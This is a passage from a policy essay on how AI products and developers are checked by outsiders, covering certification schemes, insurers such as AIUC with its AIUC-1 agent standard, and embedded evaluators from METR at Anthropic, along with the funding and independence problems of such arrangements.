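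Selection matters less to someone who only wants to predict trouble. An insurer can reasonably charge certified organisations less even if the certificate only identifies those that were already careful. But a large discount gives careless organisations a reason to apply, and the questionnaire may not keep them out. The basic certificate could then lose whatever predictive value came from selection, though the protections would still help organisations that actually had them.

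Applicants pay for the Cyber Essentials certificate, and some government contracts require it. The scheme has lasted well over five years, but only a few per cent of British businesses hold a certificate, far short of a quarter of the market. This counts somewhat against the view that an artifact will succeed if it saves both sides money. A defender of that view could reply that most small firms never face a security review, so the certificate doesn't save them any work.

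### Insurers as checkers

An insurer that covers a vendor's mistakes loses money when it approves a bad vendor, far more than TRUSTe stood to lose by approving a bad website. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to build a business on this difference. It offers insurance for AI agents, which can take actions such as changing a customer's records, and has created a standard for them called AIUC-1.

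Under AIUC-1, testers attack each certified agent every quarter, and reviewers examine the company's legal, operational and technical controls once a year. Quarterly tests suit fast-changing products much better than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that lasts three years. As Lagonsin reported in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (2026), companies can now display the AIUC-1 certificate in the same public registry that holds AI questionnaires and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. To judge how informative AIUC-1 is, buyers would need to know how many agents fail and whether certified agents cause fewer losses. An insurer is well placed to find out because it sees the claims.

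*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that insurers will check carefully. It mathematically models professional firms, such as radiology practices, that use AI and promise to compensate clients for errors their staff fail to catch. Firms with skilled staff catch more errors and expect to pay out less, so a large promise can signal skill, as education does in Spence's model. An insurer backs the promise and can audit the staff's skill.

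For example, a skilled firm might cost an insurer $1,000 a year in claims when the average firm would cost $3,000. An insurer that doesn't audit charges everyone $3,000. If only skilled firms make the promise and need the cover, the insurer keeps $2,000 from each. An audit would reveal that the firm is skilled and bring its premium down to about $1,000, so the insurer would pay for the audit and lose its profit. Bauer concludes that an insurer acting alone will buy no auditing, however little it costs. In the paper's illustrative scenario, an insurer that never audits pays out 26 cents in claims per dollar of premium from these firms, compared with 80 cents for one that audits perfectly.

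Competition should erode that profit, since a rival could offer skilled firms cheaper insurance. Bauer also considers this case, letting insurers base their prices on the firms that actually buy. The insurer then has no excess profit to protect, but an audit still costs money and earns nothing.

The conclusion depends heavily on what the insurer can gain from an audit. In this part of the model, an audit reveals a firm's skill but can't improve it, so it never prevents a claim. The insurer also considers only its profit on a single policy, not the extra customers auditing might attract. AIUC's testers, however, may find a flaw that the vendor then fixes, which would save the insurer money. The result is therefore a warning about insurers that set prices by broad category and do nothing to reduce losses, and may not apply to AIUC.

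Bauer also finds that, unless the insurer audits, a bigger insurance policy doesn't widen the range of jobs for which a given promise distinguishes skilled firms from unskilled ones. So a hospital shouldn't treat a vendor's $50 million policy as evidence of quality without knowing what the insurer examined. Bauer proposes that insurers disclose how thoroughly they audit and price the audit separately from the cover. AIUC-1 comes fairly close to this, because customers can see the certificate and find out what it involves.

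Vendors pay insurance premiums and recover some of the cost from customers. Both sides may well keep buying cover voluntarily, since it compensates them for losses. The auditing is less likely to last, because a vendor whose customers ask only for proof of insurance will probably choose the cheapest policy.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Some AI developers have recently accepted far more scrutiny than their customers demand. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information from their reports but cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants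 s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

If each assessor costs $400,000 a year, including support, six cost $2.4 million a year, not counting the time Anthropic's staff spend answering questions and reviewing drafts.

Limits on publication soon affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

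An assessor's approval is more informative if the assessor sometimes publishes findings the company won't like. There is some evidence that METR will do this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

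Deeper access may lead to more redaction, because assessors see more secrets. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers its pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. But the pilot and the October assessment addressed different questions, so comparing them gives only weak evidence of a trend.

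OpenAI kept tighter control over an outside evaluation in June 2026. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model under a non-disclosure agreement, and the company's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. A developer with that power could block a critical report, and outsiders would then see mostly favourable ones, as with New York's hiring audits.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is the most serious, because a developer that can end an assessor's access has much the same power as a factory that can replace its auditor. Throwing out a well-known assessor after a critical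 report would make Anthropic look terrible, so it would be easier to narrow the assessor's access a little each year.

It isn't clear who will pay for this work in the long run. METR takes donations. Anthropic is working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their confidence in AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such evaluators. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. Developers could pay into a common fund that assigned the assessors, as in Gujarat, but they would have to give up choosing their own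 assessors.

Embedded assessors are much too new to count as a counterexample to the cost hypothesis, even though they add work for the developer and don't replace an earlier check that cost more. Anthropic's arrangement began in October 2026 and can't reach the five-year threshold until late 2031. There was also some outside pressure, since Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Developers may also hope to reassure the public or head off stricter laws, which would fit the legitimacy explanation better than the cost one.

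The arrangement could still save work eventually if regulators, insurers and large customers accepted one assessor's report in place of their own reviews. A few million dollars a year would then be cheap for a company with thousands of business customers. These organizations would need to see enough of the evidence to rely on the report, so heavy redaction could prevent the savings that would give developers a reason to continue. An earlier sign than the arrangement's survival will be whether a developer renews an assessor's access on the same terms after a report loses it a major customer or delays a release.
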